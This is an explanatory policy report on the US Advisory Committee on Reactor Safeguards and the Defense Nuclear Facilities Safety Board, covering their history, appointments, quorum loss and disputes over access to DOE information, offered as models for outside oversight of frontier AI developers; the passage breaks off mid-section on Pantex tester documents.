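# The US reactor safeguards committee and defense nuclear safety board as models for AI oversight

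## What are the two bodies, and why were they created?

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is a panel of up to 15 experts that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear reactors in the United States. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) is an independent federal agency with five seats. It advises the Secretary of Energy on safety at the sites where the government makes, maintains and dismantles nuclear weapons and stores the waste from making them. Congress wrote the committee into law in 1957 and created the board in 1988.

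Both bodies still operate, but under more constraints than before. An executive order of May 2025 cut the committee's functions to the minimum its statute requires, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), a briefing by an advocacy group, reports that the defense board has unfilled seats and that the energy department refuses some of the board's requests for information.

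Neither body has direct authority, which is the legal power to order, stop or license an activity. The NRC does have that authority. A company may not load fuel into a power reactor without the commission's license, and the commission can later suspend that license. An adviser examines an activity and gives its judgment to a decision-maker, who is free to reject it, though an adviser may still have some binding powers. The DNFSB cannot make the Secretary of Energy shut a building, but the *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023), its founding law as amended to that year, lets it issue subpoenas and require reports from the Secretary.

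### Who runs the plants and who regulates them

American nuclear work began as a government monopoly. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a history the Library of Congress produced under an agreement with the board, traces this monopoly to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The Army owned the factories and hired private corporations to run them, and nobody outside the project checked its safety. In 1946 Congress transferred all of this work to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which kept the contractors and continued to oversee its own safety.

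The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private electricity companies own reactors, provided that the AEC licensed them, first to build and then to operate. The AEC therefore had to make nuclear weapons, promote civilian nuclear power, and protect the public from its dangers. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, the NRC's official history, judge that these jobs proved incompatible inside a single agency. The commissioners cared about accidents, if only because one bad accident could end the industry, but they worried more immediately that the industry would never get started. Commissioner Willard Libby feared in 1955 that its benefits would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation."

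Congress ended the combination on the civilian side in 1974. By then, Senator Abraham Ribicoff complained, it was hard to tell "where the commission ends and the industry begins." The Energy Reorganization Act abolished the AEC and gave its licensing and regulation to the new NRC. The NRC opened in January 1975 and has never been responsible for building reactors or promoting the industry. A civilian reactor today therefore has a private owner and a separate federal regulator.

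The weapons plants instead passed to a short-lived research agency and then, in 1977, to the new Department of Energy (DOE). The department owns the plants and is responsible for their operation through its contractors, but it also writes and enforces their nuclear safety rules. Its weapons arm, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), is in charge of weapons production. The defense board's statute describes the Secretary of Energy as "operator and regulator" of the same facilities.

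Offenhauer explains how this difference in ownership changed the way each side handled safety. To grant or refuse a license, AEC staff needed standards they could defend in public. They wrote binding regulations, took comments on drafts, and faced hearings and lawsuits. On the weapons side, staff wrote orders into contracts without public notice, and contractors tended to treat the orders as goals to reach eventually. The government could in theory cancel the contract of a company that ignored them, but it needed the company to meet production targets, so the threat had little effect.

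### The reactor committee, 1947 to 1957

The AEC set up its first outside safety panel, the Reactor Safeguard Committee, in 1947, within a year of taking over from the Army. Edward Teller, the physicist best known for his work on the hydrogen bomb, chaired it. *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (Nuclear News, 2023), by a senior adviser on the committee's staff, repeats Teller's remark that the panel was "about as popular—and as necessary—as a traffic cop." In 1950 the AEC added a second panel to advise on where to put reactors, including on earthquakes and water. It merged the two in 1953 under the committee's present name.

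An early question was whether a reactor needed a sealed containment structure, or whether distance from towns and filtered ventilation were enough. The committee accepted distance and filters for the military's first large reactors and later asked for containment at commercial ones. The AEC was not legally required to follow the committee's recommendations or reply to them.

The committee mattered more once private companies began to apply for licenses. Reactor designs varied so much, and engineers had so little experience of running them, that the AEC could not write general standards and had to judge each application individually. Its staff reviewed the proposed site, design and operating plan. The committee, made up of part-time consultants, then did its own review, and both opinions went to the commissioners. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the merged committee, told Congress in 1956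 that deciding whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment." Much therefore depended on whose judgment the commissioners followed, and on whether anyone else learned that the staff and the committee had disagreed.

That same year the AEC approved construction of the Fermi reactor, between Detroit and Toledo, even though the safeguards committee had expressed doubts in a letter, which the AEC would not release. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, was furious. Its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, asked his staff whether a separate agency should take over regulation. Walker and Wellock report that the staff advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to find qualified people willing to work only on regulation.

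Anderson settled for smaller reforms. He proposed to make the advisory committee a statutory body, publish its reports on license applications, and hold a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all of these proposals but gave way because Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted. Private insurers would cover a reactor for at most $60 million, far too little for a serious accident, and the bill added $500 million of government coverage. A General Electric executive had told Congress that without such a law his company would stop work on a plant already under construction. The Price-Anderson Act passed in August 1957 with Anderson's reforms, including the committee's statutory status.

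From then on, the committee had to review every application to build or operate a nuclear power plant, and the AEC could no longer dispense with the committee. It also periodically looked at some of the government's weapons reactors, including the N-reactor at Hanford in Washington State and those at Savannah River in South Carolina. When Congress broke up the AEC, the committee moved to the NRC and its work became almost entirely civilian. An NRC regulation, *§ 1.13 Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, still lets it review a DOE facility, but only if the department asks.

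### The weapons plants and the alarm after Chernobyl

In March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The NRC responded by putting resident inspectors at every licensed plant and paying far more attention to operator training. Few of these changes reached the weapons complex. A panel under the engineer John Crawford, later one of the defense board's first members, told the Secretary of Energy in 1981 that the department had not updated its policies to match the NRC's new requirements and lagged behind industry in its rules for training reactor operators. Secrecy kept outside pressure low. Weapons production was also heavy in the early 1980s, and busy plants put off maintenance.

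Documents released in 1983 showed that the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had discharged 2.4 million pounds of mercury. Environmental groups sued, and in 1984 a federal judge ruled that hazardous-waste law applied to the plant, which DOE had denied. Hearings that Senator John Glenn began in 1985 established that more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked over three decades from a uranium plant at Fernald, in his home state of Ohio. Between 1979 and 1987, the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, wrote 21 reports on the weapons complex for Glenn and others, and repeatedly concluded that DOE's safety oversight needed more independence. The court ruling and later laws brought in outside environmental regulators, but DOE continued to regulate its own nuclear safety.

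On April 26, 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive fallout across Europe. Hanford's N-reactor, which also used graphite in its core, was the only American reactor even superficially like it. Energy Secretary John Herrington asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the weapons reactors. The study, published in October 1987, found that they did not share the Chernobyl reactor's instability, but it harshly criticized nearly everything else. The reactors had filters instead of the containment used at civilian reactors, and the panel saw "significant uncertainties" about how much radioactivity the filters would hold back in a major accident. It also suspected cracks in reactors at Savannah River.

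Its most consequential finding was that the department had relied almost entirely on its contractors to notice safety problems and propose remedies, partly because their staff had more technical skill and experience than its own. The danger of this reliance was already on record. Between 1979 and 1986, according to a Senate report that Offenhauer cites, four Savannah River reactors ran at power levels well above what their emergency cooling could have handled in an accident. DOE began to reduce the power only in late 1986, after the academy's reviewers and a Senate committee had pressed it to.

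### Why Congress chose an adviser

By May 1987 even DOE accepted that it needed some permanent outside review. Congress was debating how much power to give the reviewer. One House bill would have put the weapons plants under the NRC. Another, from Representative Norman Dicks, would have created a safety administrator able to suspend operations. Glenn's Senate bill proposed a board that could only make recommendations, though critics read the bill as requiring the President's agreement before the Secretary could reject some of them.

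The NRC did not want the job. Its representatives cited a shortage of resources and the technical differences between power reactors and weapons plants, and they wanted to keep civilian and military nuclear work separate.

The more serious objection was military. The reactors at Savannah River were the country's only source of tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the yield of nuclear weapons. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so an arsenal without fresh supplies gradually weakens. A regulator able to keep those reactors shut would have had a say over the size of the nuclear deterrent. Defense officials and their allies in Congress spoke of "unilateral disarmament." The Senate Armed Services Committee also worried that a board with a loosely worded mandate might pursue remote risks regardless of cost, or that opponents of nuclear weapons might sue to make it do so. The committee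 therefore adopted the civilian standard of "adequate protection," which does not require perfect safety, and had the board consider whether its proposals were technically and economically feasible.

Those who wanted a stronger body could point to past cases in which advisers had warned the weapons program and officials had ignored them. The reactor committee itself had called containment "essential" at the N-reactor in the late 1950s, but the reactor went into service without it. A 1966 report urging major safety reforms did not come to light for 21 years. DOE answered that advice would now be public, so a Secretary could not quietly ignore it. Glenn doubted this because much of what the board and the department would discuss was classified. His argument was stronger, since publicity can put pressure on a Secretary only over matters the public is allowed to know about.

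The compromise left the decision with the Secretary, who must answer each formal recommendation in writing and publish the answer. If the Secretary rejects a recommendation, the board can reaffirm or revise it, and the Secretary must then send Congress a final decision with reasons. The President decides only when the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety. Congress also provided that nothing the board did or failed to do in reviewing a new plant could delay its construction.

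President Reagan signed the DNFSB into law on September 29, 1988, as part of the annual defense authorization act. The next day, a congressional hearing released a memo by DuPont, the contractor at Savannah River, on 30 serious accidents at the site's reactors. By the time the board began operating in October 1989, the major production plants were all idle for safety reasons. Glenn and others remained uneasy, and the act provided for a review after five years of whether the board needed stronger powers. The board later reported to Congress that lawmakers had been right to make it an adviser, but this is weak evidence because the board was judging its own design.

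The military argument soon lost most of its force because production of new weapons material stopped for good in 1992, with the end of the Cold War. Congress kept the arrangement anyway. The argument may now be regaining some force, because DOE and the NNSA are trying to increase weapons production again.

The federal regulation on the committee and the board's statute fix most of the terms compared here.

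| | Reactor committee (ACRS) | Defense board (DNFSB) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it advises | The NRC's commissioners | The Secretary of Energy, and the President in case of an imminent or severe threat |
| Size | At most 15 members | Five members, no more than three from one party |
| Who appoints | The NRC's commissioners | The President, with the Senate's consent |
| Access | Reviews safety studies and license applications that come to the NRC | "Prompt and unfettered access" to sites, staff and information, with exceptions for people who lack a clearance or a need to know |
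| Publication | Reports on license applications are public, and most meetings are open | Recommendations and the Secretary's answers appear in the Federal Register, without classified material |
| Effect of advice | The commissioners weigh it and decide | The Secretary must answer in writing and may reject it |

The reactor safeguards committee advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates reactors but does not run them. The defense nuclear safety board advises the Department of Energy, which owns the plants the board inspects. Energy Secretary John Herrington wanted to appoint the board's members himself, but Congress gave that power to the President.

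Both bodies were created to deal with hazards that only specialists can assess, at sites where the operator knows more than anyone outside. In 1956 hardly anyone could say how a large fast breeder reactor would behave near a city, and in 1987 the government could not properly check the contractors who ran its own reactors. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, likewise know their unreleased models better than any outsider does. A standing panel of experts with a right to inspect and to publish is one way to narrow that gap in knowledge, and a government can create one even if it is unwilling or not yet able to set up a licensing agency. An AI panel would still need an agency or official to advise, as the reactor committee advised a licensing agency and the defense board advised a cabinet secretary.

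## Who sits on them, and what happens when seats are empty?

An adviser that cannot give orders has to persuade, so its influence depends heavily on who its members are and who picked them. Since October 2025, the defense board has had one member and four empty seats.

### The reactor committee's part-time experts

The law establishing the committee, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, is one paragraph long. Besides capping membership at 15, it sets four-year terms and lets the members choose their own chair. Members work part time and receive a fee for each day of committee work, plus expenses. The law sets no minimum size or quorum and requires no particular field of expertise. The NRC's *ACRS Committee Membership List* (2022) has ten names, so the committee can run well below its maximum without losing any legal power.

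The law doesn't limit how many terms a member of the reactor safeguards committee can serve, according to the NRC's *Organization and Functions, Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2023). Members normally serve no more than three, or 12 years. The NRC lists their fields as nuclear engineering, risk assessment, chemistry, plant operations, severe accidents, metallurgy, digital control systems, heat transfer, and mechanical, civil and electrical engineering. The committee hires consultants for particular problems. A 1977 law also requires it to run a fellowship program that assigns engineers and scientists to specific tasks for two years at a time.

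Subcommittees gather and analyze information for the full committee to consider. The NRC's *ACRS Subcommittee Structure* (2025) describes reviews organized around individual reactor designs, along with six technical subcommittees, a research subcommittee and a planning subcommittee. Every member supports the reviews of reactor designs and of safety research, so specialists in all the committee's fields help review each new design.

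The reactor safeguards committee has a support office led by an executive director, according to the NRC. One branch of the office handles appointments, pay, records and the budget, and the other schedules the subcommittees' topics and supplies technical information. The committee is independent of the NRC staff, whose safety reviews it checks, and reports directly to the commissioners.

The conflict-of-interest rules are fairly permissive. A call for candidates in the Federal Register (2026), the government's journal of official notices, allows applicants to work in the nuclear industry or have money in it, though this may restrict what they can do on the committee. Every member needs a security clearance, and federal law on advisory committees requires a balance of viewpoints. According to an earlier call in the Federal Register (2020), the commission considers how far a candidate's interests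 would limit participation, and the candidate must settle any conflict before the final appointment, which can mean selling shares or giving up contracts and grants.

A flat ban on industry ties would exclude many of the people who know reactors best, and an AI panel would have the same trouble finding experts with no link to a developer. Under the looser rule, though, a member with ties to a reactor company may have to sit out the reviews where their knowledge would be most useful.

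### The defense board and its staff

Congress was much more specific about who can serve on the defense board. Under the DNFSB's statute, members must be civilians, US citizens and "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety." The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people for the President, who does not have to choose from it. No member may work for DOE or one of its contractors, or have a significant financial relationship with either.

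The ban applies only while a member is in office. Patricia Lee, now the only member, spent two decades in leadership roles at the Savannah River National Laboratory, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Her last colleague, Thomas Summers, was a retired Air Force colonel who had also worked with the NNSA. Shortly before he left, he said in an interview for Barber's *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog's future* (2025) that he was open to a job in the administration or with a contractor. Members can therefore come from the weapons complex and return to it. This gives the board people who know the plants, but a member may be reviewing a past or future employer.

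A permanent staff does most of the work, because the five board members cannot inspect the whole weapons complex themselves. The statute caps that staff at the equivalent of 130 full-time employees. The DNFSB requests 120 in its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), about 80 of them technical. Their specialties include explosives, fire protection, ventilation and preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions. Most of the technical staff have master's degrees, and many came from the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, weapons work or civilian nuclear power. Recruitment does not seem to be the difficulty, since Summers told Barber that about 300 people had applied for two resident inspector positions.

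Resident inspectors work at five of DOE's ten active defense nuclear sites. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office) lists them in *Opportunities Exist to Further Improve Management and Planning* (2025): Hanford, Los Alamos, Savannah River, Oak Ridge (which includes Y-12), and the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. The inspectors send the board weekly reports. Other staff engineers report monthly on the five sites without residents. Since fiscal 2023 the board has also had a formal program for safety allegations, many of them from plant workers.

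### What each way of appointing protects against

The NRC's commissioners can fill a seat easily because they can advertise, interview and appoint advisers without waiting for the White House or the Senate. The danger is that they will choose people who agree with them. The NRC has no production targets to protect, which reduces this danger, but commissioners who want faster licensing might still prefer undemanding members. The requirement for balanced viewpoints and the committee's right to choose its own chair both discourage this, though neither would stop a determined commission.

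The same method would have been riskier at DOE, because board members appointed by the Secretary of Energy would have owed their seats to the operator they were reviewing. Presidential appointment, Senate consent and the cap of three members from one party make it hard for a Secretary to fill the board with friends, but they don't prevent vacancies. The President, for whom the Secretary works, can weaken the board by nominating no one, and the Senate can do the same by not voting on nominees.

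The appointment process is slow even when everyone cooperates. Summers and Lee each waited roughly two years between the first contact from the White House and Senate confirmation, according to *Morning Briefing* (2025) from Exchange Monitor, a trade publication that covers the weapons complex. A member's five-year term begins when the previous term ends, even if the seat is empty, so a late confirmation shortens the member's service. Lee joined in July 2024, nearly two years into a term that ends in October 2027. The statute allows a second term only to members whom the Senate confirmed more than two years into their first, so Lee was confirmed about three months too early to qualify.

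The board last had all five members in 2017. From 2019 until October 2023, it fell to three members, the minimum for a quorum, at some point every year.

### The quorum rules

The defense nuclear safety board needs three members for a quorum and ordinarily cannot issue a formal recommendation without one. Congress added an exception that lets the chair exercise the board's powers, in consultation with another member, for up to one year after the board loses its quorum.

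Recommendations and new investigations carry extra conditions. The chair must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of the board losing its quorum, then wait another 30 days before acting. Another member must agree to the recommendation or investigation, and the chair must report it to the same committees within 30 days. These conditions stop one person from speaking for the whole board, but they also mean the exception needs at least two members.

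DNFSB members must leave when their terms expire, unless their departure "would result in the loss of a quorum." Congress added this limit in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020. Two outside assessments in 2018, by the National Academy of Public Administration and the NRC's inspector general, had traced the agency's low morale and weak performance mainly to a "divisive and dysfunctional relationship" among the members. DNFSB officials told GAO that the limit was meant to move out members who were not cooperating. It succeeded in that respect, since everyone who was on the board in 2018 has left. A staff satisfaction score rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 by 2024.

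But forcing members out on time works only if their replacements are ready. The statute therefore gives the President 180 days after a term expires to send the Senate a nominee. A President who misses that deadline must send the Senate Armed Services Committee an explanation and a plan for nominating someone within the next 90 days. If those 90 days pass without a nominee, the President must report to the committee again at least every 90 days, but faces no other penalty.

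### From three members to one

The board first lost its quorum in October 2023, when one of its three members resigned. The exception for small boards seems to have worked as Congress intended. In January 2024, with only two members, the board still issued a formal recommendation on moving radioactive material around the Los Alamos site, where planners had failed to analyze accidents such as a truck going off a steep cliff. Lee's arrival that July restored the quorum.

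The quorum lasted about six months, until Chair Joyce Connery retired on January 31, 2025, leaving only Summers and Lee. President Biden had nominated William White, a former head of DOE's cleanup office, to the board in May 2024, but the Senate adjourned without voting on him, as Exchange Monitor's *With Connery departure, DNFSB slips to 2 members, loses quorum* (2025) reports. The board notified Congress of the lost quorum within days. From early March, Summers could have issued a recommendation as acting chair with Lee's agreement, but when GAO published its review in September, the board's latest recommendation was still the one from January 2024.

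Summers's term ended on October 18, 2025. To protect the board's quorum of three, members can stay past the end of their terms until a successor arrives, but only if leaving would break the quorum. The board had just two members and already lacked a quorum, so Summers had to leave. GAO had described this outcome six weeks earlier. One new member before October 18 would have restored the quorum and allowed Summers to stay, but the board needed two new members to restore it once he had left.

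His departure also ended the temporary exception early. It would have run until the end of January 2026, but it requires a chair and another member, and Lee was the only member left. It is also unclear whether the board has a chair. *Nuclear News* called Lee the acting chair, but she signs her letters to the Secretary and to Congress as "Board Member." Under the statute, the President designates the chair, and the vice chair fills in if the post is vacant. Summers had held both roles, so "Board Member" is probably Lee's correct title. This matters because a subpoena must be signed by the chair or a member the chair has designated.

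Now that the year has passed, the board needs three members to issue recommendations, so adding a second would not be enough. Officials also told GAO that the board could not hold hearings without a quorum. This is a little puzzling, since the statute expressly lets fewer members hold them, though a single member may need the board's authorization.

Summers tried to preserve the board's binding power to issue reporting requirements, which oblige the Energy Secretary to provide a report or briefing. In a DNFSB letter of October 17, 2025, he and Lee told Secretary Chris Wright that Summers would delegate certain authorities as he left, including this one. Senior staff can now issue reporting requirements.

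The staff have kept working. Allison Bawden, a GAO director, told The Spokesman-Review, a Washington State newspaper, that GAO had seen no evidence of safety eroding while the board lacked a quorum. This is some reassurance about daily operations, but much weaker evidence about rare, severe accidents, which may not happen for decades even at a badly run plant.

### Does the department still have to answer?

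During 2026 DOE stopped responding to many of the board's requests while cutting back the board staff's access to meetings and documents. Some career DOE officials cited the board's lack of a quorum as a reason. Lee rejected this in a DNFSB letter of April 29, 2026. She wrote that the Secretary's duty to cooperate fully, including by answering reporting requirements, "is not contingent upon the Board maintaining quorum." She added that the chair's authorities and some of the board's functions had been delegated to others, as the law allows.

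Lee has the better argument on access to sites, people and information. The statute places the duty on the Secretary and does not make it depend on how many members are in office. It allows the Secretary to refuse information only when someone lacks a clearance or a need to know, so a vacancy on the board is not a ground for refusal. An official could reply that the law requires whatever access "the Board considers necessary," and that one member is not the board. But the temporary exception shows that Congress expected the board to keep working with vacancies, and nothing in the text suspends the Secretary's duty when the exception expires.

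It is less clear whether the staff can create new reporting requirements. The statute gives that power to "the Board." It lets the chair delegate control over staff, organization and spending, but does not clearly let a departing chair delegate the board's binding powers to employees for use after he leaves. In GAO's reading, after a year without a quorum the agency could offer DOE essentially only non-binding advice. If that is right, a reporting requirement that the staff issued after January 2026 may have no legal force. The same doubt applies to the April letter, which cited the binding power to require a report within 30 days.

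That doubt does not apply to older obligations, and DOE missed several of those too. In January 2022, when it had a quorum, the board required a yearly report on how well DOE prevents accidental nuclear chain reactions. DOE did not deliver the one due on January 31, 2026. It also failed to deliver work it had promised in response to the board's Recommendation 2020-1, on the department's nuclear safety rules. DOE had already postponed part of that work, a new safety order, in December 2024, when the board still had three members, so the lack of a quorum cannot explain that delay.

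The quorum argument does not appear to be the department's official position either. DOE officials told GAO in 2025 that the state of the board did not affect their daily dealings with it. A March 10, 2026 memorandum from two senior officials to field offices restricts what employees may share, but it relies on the limits of the board's jurisdiction and does not mention the quorum.

Wright never gave the board his own view. Lee told Congress in a DNFSB report of July 10, 2026 that Wright had not responded to the April letter. The weak legal argument has therefore done the department little harm so far. Lee can write to the Secretary and complain to Congress, but a board with three members could turn an unanswered safety concern into a formal recommendation and require the Secretary to accept or reject it in public.

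### Has anyone been nominated?

Summers told Barber in October 2025 that, as he understood it, the administration was vetting two candidates. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reported that the board had also sent the White House a list of possible nominees. The 180-day deadline for replacing Summers passed in mid-April 2026. On May 7, *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (Exchange Monitor, 2026) reported that President Trump had not nominated anyone to the board since returning to office in January 2025. Lee was still the only member in late August, according to *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (nuclear-news, 2026), a campaign appeal.

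It is hard to tell whether the seats are empty because of policy or neglect. The White House has twice asked Congress for $45 million for the agency, more than the $42 million Congress provided for fiscal 2026, and it supports a larger staff. Summers took the budget request as a sign that the administration valued the board. An administration that wanted to close the agency would be unlikely to ask for more inspectors. The administration could want technical help without formal recommendations, or it could simply have given a small agency's vacancies low priority.

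Lee's term ends on October 18, 2027. If two new members join before then, she can stay on to preserve the quorum. If they do not, she must leave, as Summers did, and the board will have no members. If the candidates Summers mentioned take as long to appoint as the last two members did, they would join at about the time Lee's term ends.

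## What are they entitled to see?

A company that wants to build or run a civilian reactor needs a license, so it has a strong reason to answer questions about safety. DOE needs no license to run its weapons plants and loses little by ignoring an outsider's question. Congress therefore gave the defense board legal rights of access that the reactor committee does not have. In 2026 DOE began to deny the board access to meetings, reports and schedules that it had shared for years.

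### The reactor committee

A company applying for a reactor license sends the NRC a safety analysis. It describes the site, the design, the accidents that could happen, and the equipment that would control them. NRC staff check the analysis, question the company, and write their own safety evaluation. The committee reads both documents. A subcommittee then questions the company's engineers and the NRC staff, and the full committee does the same before writing to the commissioners.

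Members can therefore compare two accounts of the same reactor and ask the staff why they accepted a company's assumption. But the one-paragraph law behind the committee gives it no subpoena power and no inspectors. The committee relies on the NRC, which can withhold a license until a company answers. This works well for anything an application covers, but if the company leaves something out and the NRC staff miss it, committee members have few ways to find it themselves.

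### The defense board's legal rights

Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy*, the Secretary must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information "the Board considers necessary" for its work, so the board decides what it needs to see.

The Secretary may refuse information only to a person who lacks a security clearance or who "does not need such access in connection with the duties of such person." Both grounds concern individuals, so if one engineer lacks a clearance, the board can send one who has it. The Secretary must put each refusal of a written request in writing. By January 1 and July 1 each year, the board must send the congressional defense committees a list of refusals, and the Secretary must send them a separate list with a reason for each one.

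Contractors must give the board the same access, but only to the extent that their contracts require it or they consent. Private companies run the plants and hold many of the engineering documents, so the board depends partly on DOE to write this duty into its contracts.

The DNFSB's statute gives the board some stronger tools. The Secretary must meet the board's reporting requirements even when the information is classified. The board can also subpoena witnesses and documents for a hearing, and if someone disobeys, a federal court can order them to comply and punish them for contempt. The statute sets no penalty for a Secretary who ignores a reporting requirement.

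Congress also excluded the Navy's reactor program and the transport of nuclear explosives from the board's jurisdiction. The board's functions do not include "the safety of atomic weapons", but it may see any information about weapons that it needs for its other work.

### Order 140.1 and the response of Congress

For two decades DOE staff dealt with the board under a manual whose first version DOE and the board wrote together in 1996. In May 2018 DOE replaced it with Order 140.1. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), a review requested by congressional committees, describes the department's reasons. Senior officials thought the manual had blurred the line between DOE, which owns and regulates the plants, and its outside advisers. The directors of DOE's national laboratories had complained in 2017 that the board had become the "de facto regulator" of all the department's operations, including some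 with no link to weapons. These objections had some basis, because the manual said the board could accept or reject DOE's plans for carrying out recommendations, a power the statute does not give it.

DOE wrote the new order without the board and sent the chairman a draft 18 days before issuing the final version. The order left out the words "as the Board considers necessary," so DOE would decide what the board needed. It let officials withhold deliberative information, meaning drafts and internal advice that precede an agency's decision. It exempted nuclear facilities in the lower hazard categories. It also defined the public as people outside a site's boundary, which excluded the plants' own workers. ProPublica reported that DOE officials also had to speak to the board "with one voice."

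The effects appeared quickly. At a hearing that August, the board's staff testified that they had struggled since May to get information about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and safety problems in the plutonium facility there (Insurance Journal, 2018). DOE officials denied that the department was changing its approach to safety. At Pantex, the NNSA stopped letting board staff watch the closed discussions in which specialists judge whether a planned operation on a nuclear explosive is safe. Board staff had attended such meetings since at least 1993. Participants briefed them afterward instead, but Bruce Hamilton, then the board's chairman, said this was no substitute and asked Energy Secretary Rick Perry whether DOE had formally decided to keep the staff out, Exchange Monitor reported. His objection was reasonable, because a summary can easily leave out doubts that someone raised and the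 group dismissed.

Congress settled most of these points in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, which became law in December 2019. The act replaced "ready access" with the stronger "prompt and unfettered access." It explicitly extended the board's mission to workers and gave the board access to facilities in every hazard category. It also barred the board from publishing deliberative information it receives from DOE, which implies that the board is entitled to receive it. DOE issued a revised directive, Order 140.1A, in June 2020, 25 months after the original.

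GAO published its review that October and concluded that Order 140.1 had conflicted with the law even before Congress amended it. The earlier statute let the board decide what it needed and contained no exception for drafts. DOE disagreed, but GAO noted that the only legal analysis the department supplied was a draft opinion on whether "the public" includes workers.

GAO also identified a disagreement that the amendments had not resolved. The board read the phrase about a person who "does not need such access" as the ordinary need-to-know rule for individuals. Some lawyers at DOE and the NNSA suggested that it let the Secretary refuse access for other reasons too. DOE had no written interpretation. GAO recommended that the two agencies write down a common understanding, and both agreed. DOE rejected another recommendation to train its staff more thoroughly on the revised order.

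### The 2022 agreement and the quiet years

In 2021 Congress directed DOE and the board to negotiate a memorandum of understanding. They signed it in February 2022 and added a supplementary agreement a few months later. According to the board, the two documents recorded its access to NNSA safety meetings, site databases, and schedules for updating each facility's safety basis (the documented analysis of its hazards and the controls that contain them). The documents also set out how DOE would share proposed changes to its safety rules.

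DOE refused none of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's access requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE green-lighted DNFSB access to nuclear sites in first half of 2022* (2022). The board told Congress on July 1, 2025 that it had no denials to report for the previous six months either (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2025).

DOE can point to a good deal of cooperation in fiscal 2025. In its annual report to Congress, the Department of Energy (2026) counted more than 3,000 documents that it gave the board that year in answer to 181 requests. It also completed responses to 13 reporting requirements. The report came out in May 2026, during the present dispute, but its figures are almost no evidence about the dispute because they stop in September 2025, and the board dates the growing number of unanswered staff requests to October 2025.

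### From delay to refusal

An early sign of trouble came from the Nevada National Security Site, the former nuclear test site northwest of Las Vegas. Scientists in an underground laboratory there run subcritical experiments, which use explosives and nuclear material such as plutonium without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. NNSA leaders were considering whether to exempt the laboratory from some of DOE's requirements on fire suppression, protection of the people inside, and underground facilities. The agency's own expert analysis had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable.

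The board's staff also had concerns and spent five months trying to discuss them with the NNSA, which conditionally approved the exemption during that time. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) described the episode to Congress on January 6, 2026, and noted that the Secretary had not formally denied the board any information. The delay did as much damage as a denial would have, because the board lost its chance to advise before the decision.

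Formal denials followed within weeks. In January the NNSA refused to restore the board staff's access to a call held every two months on which headquarters and the sites discuss safety problems. It said the call was only for its own personnel and contractors. It supplied the written presentations, but these omitted much of what people said on the call.

On March 10, James McConnell of the NNSA and Greg Sosson of DOE's cleanup office sent site managers a memorandum prohibiting staff from sharing drafts of safety standards or "executive deliberative information" with the board. Employees who doubted that a request was within the board's authority were to withhold the information, tell the board that DOE needed to review the request, and refer it to headquarters and the general counsel's office. Where the memorandum conflicted with existing DOE orders, it would prevail until DOE rewrote them.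 Two months later, DOE still told Congress in its annual report that Order 140.1A governed its dealings with the board.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) wrote to Congress again on July 10 and listed eight explicit denials of access since the start of the year. It called its access problems the most significant in its history. Besides the safety call, the NNSA had barred the board's staff from planning meetings for subcritical experiments and from sessions on prioritizing upgrades to buildings and safety equipment. Staff had observed the upgrade sessions for a decade. The other five denials concerned documents, including a weekly report from Y-12 that the NNSA withdrew because it contained "deliberative or pre-decisional" information.

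Two of the denials involved redactions in Nevada. On January 29 the NNSA stopped, without warning, sending the board's staff regular reports from two managers at its Nevada office, along with notices of facilities about to start up. The reports resumed after the staff asked again in March, but the NNSA blacked out anything it classed as unrelated to a defense nuclear facility. It redacted a schedule of safety basis work in the same way.

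The board says the missing passages contain information it needs to judge safety at facilities within its jurisdiction. This is plausible because a power failure or a shortage of firefighters elsewhere on a site could affect a nuclear building. But the board cannot prove it, as only the NNSA knows what it removed.

The hardest denial to defend concerns Pantex. The NNSA had approved permanent exemptions from DOE's safety basis requirements for a secure area at the plant and for a project to stage nuclear material there. The board asked for the technical reviews behind the approvals so it could check whether the exemptions were sound. On June 2 the NNSA refused, because it had decided that the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes." The board was asking for the safety reasons behind decisions the NNSA had already made, not for a part in making them.

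### When does silence count as refusal?

A dispute outside the eight has perhaps the most direct bearing on an accident. Workers at Pantex use electrical testers when they assemble, take apart and refurbish nuclear explosives. Stray electrical energy that enters a nuclear explosive can be very dangerous, and some of the testers also confirm that a weapon's own safety components work. The board's staff began reviewing the testers and asked for 33 documents: 4 from NNSA headquarters, 16 from Pantex and 13 from Sandia National Laboratories.

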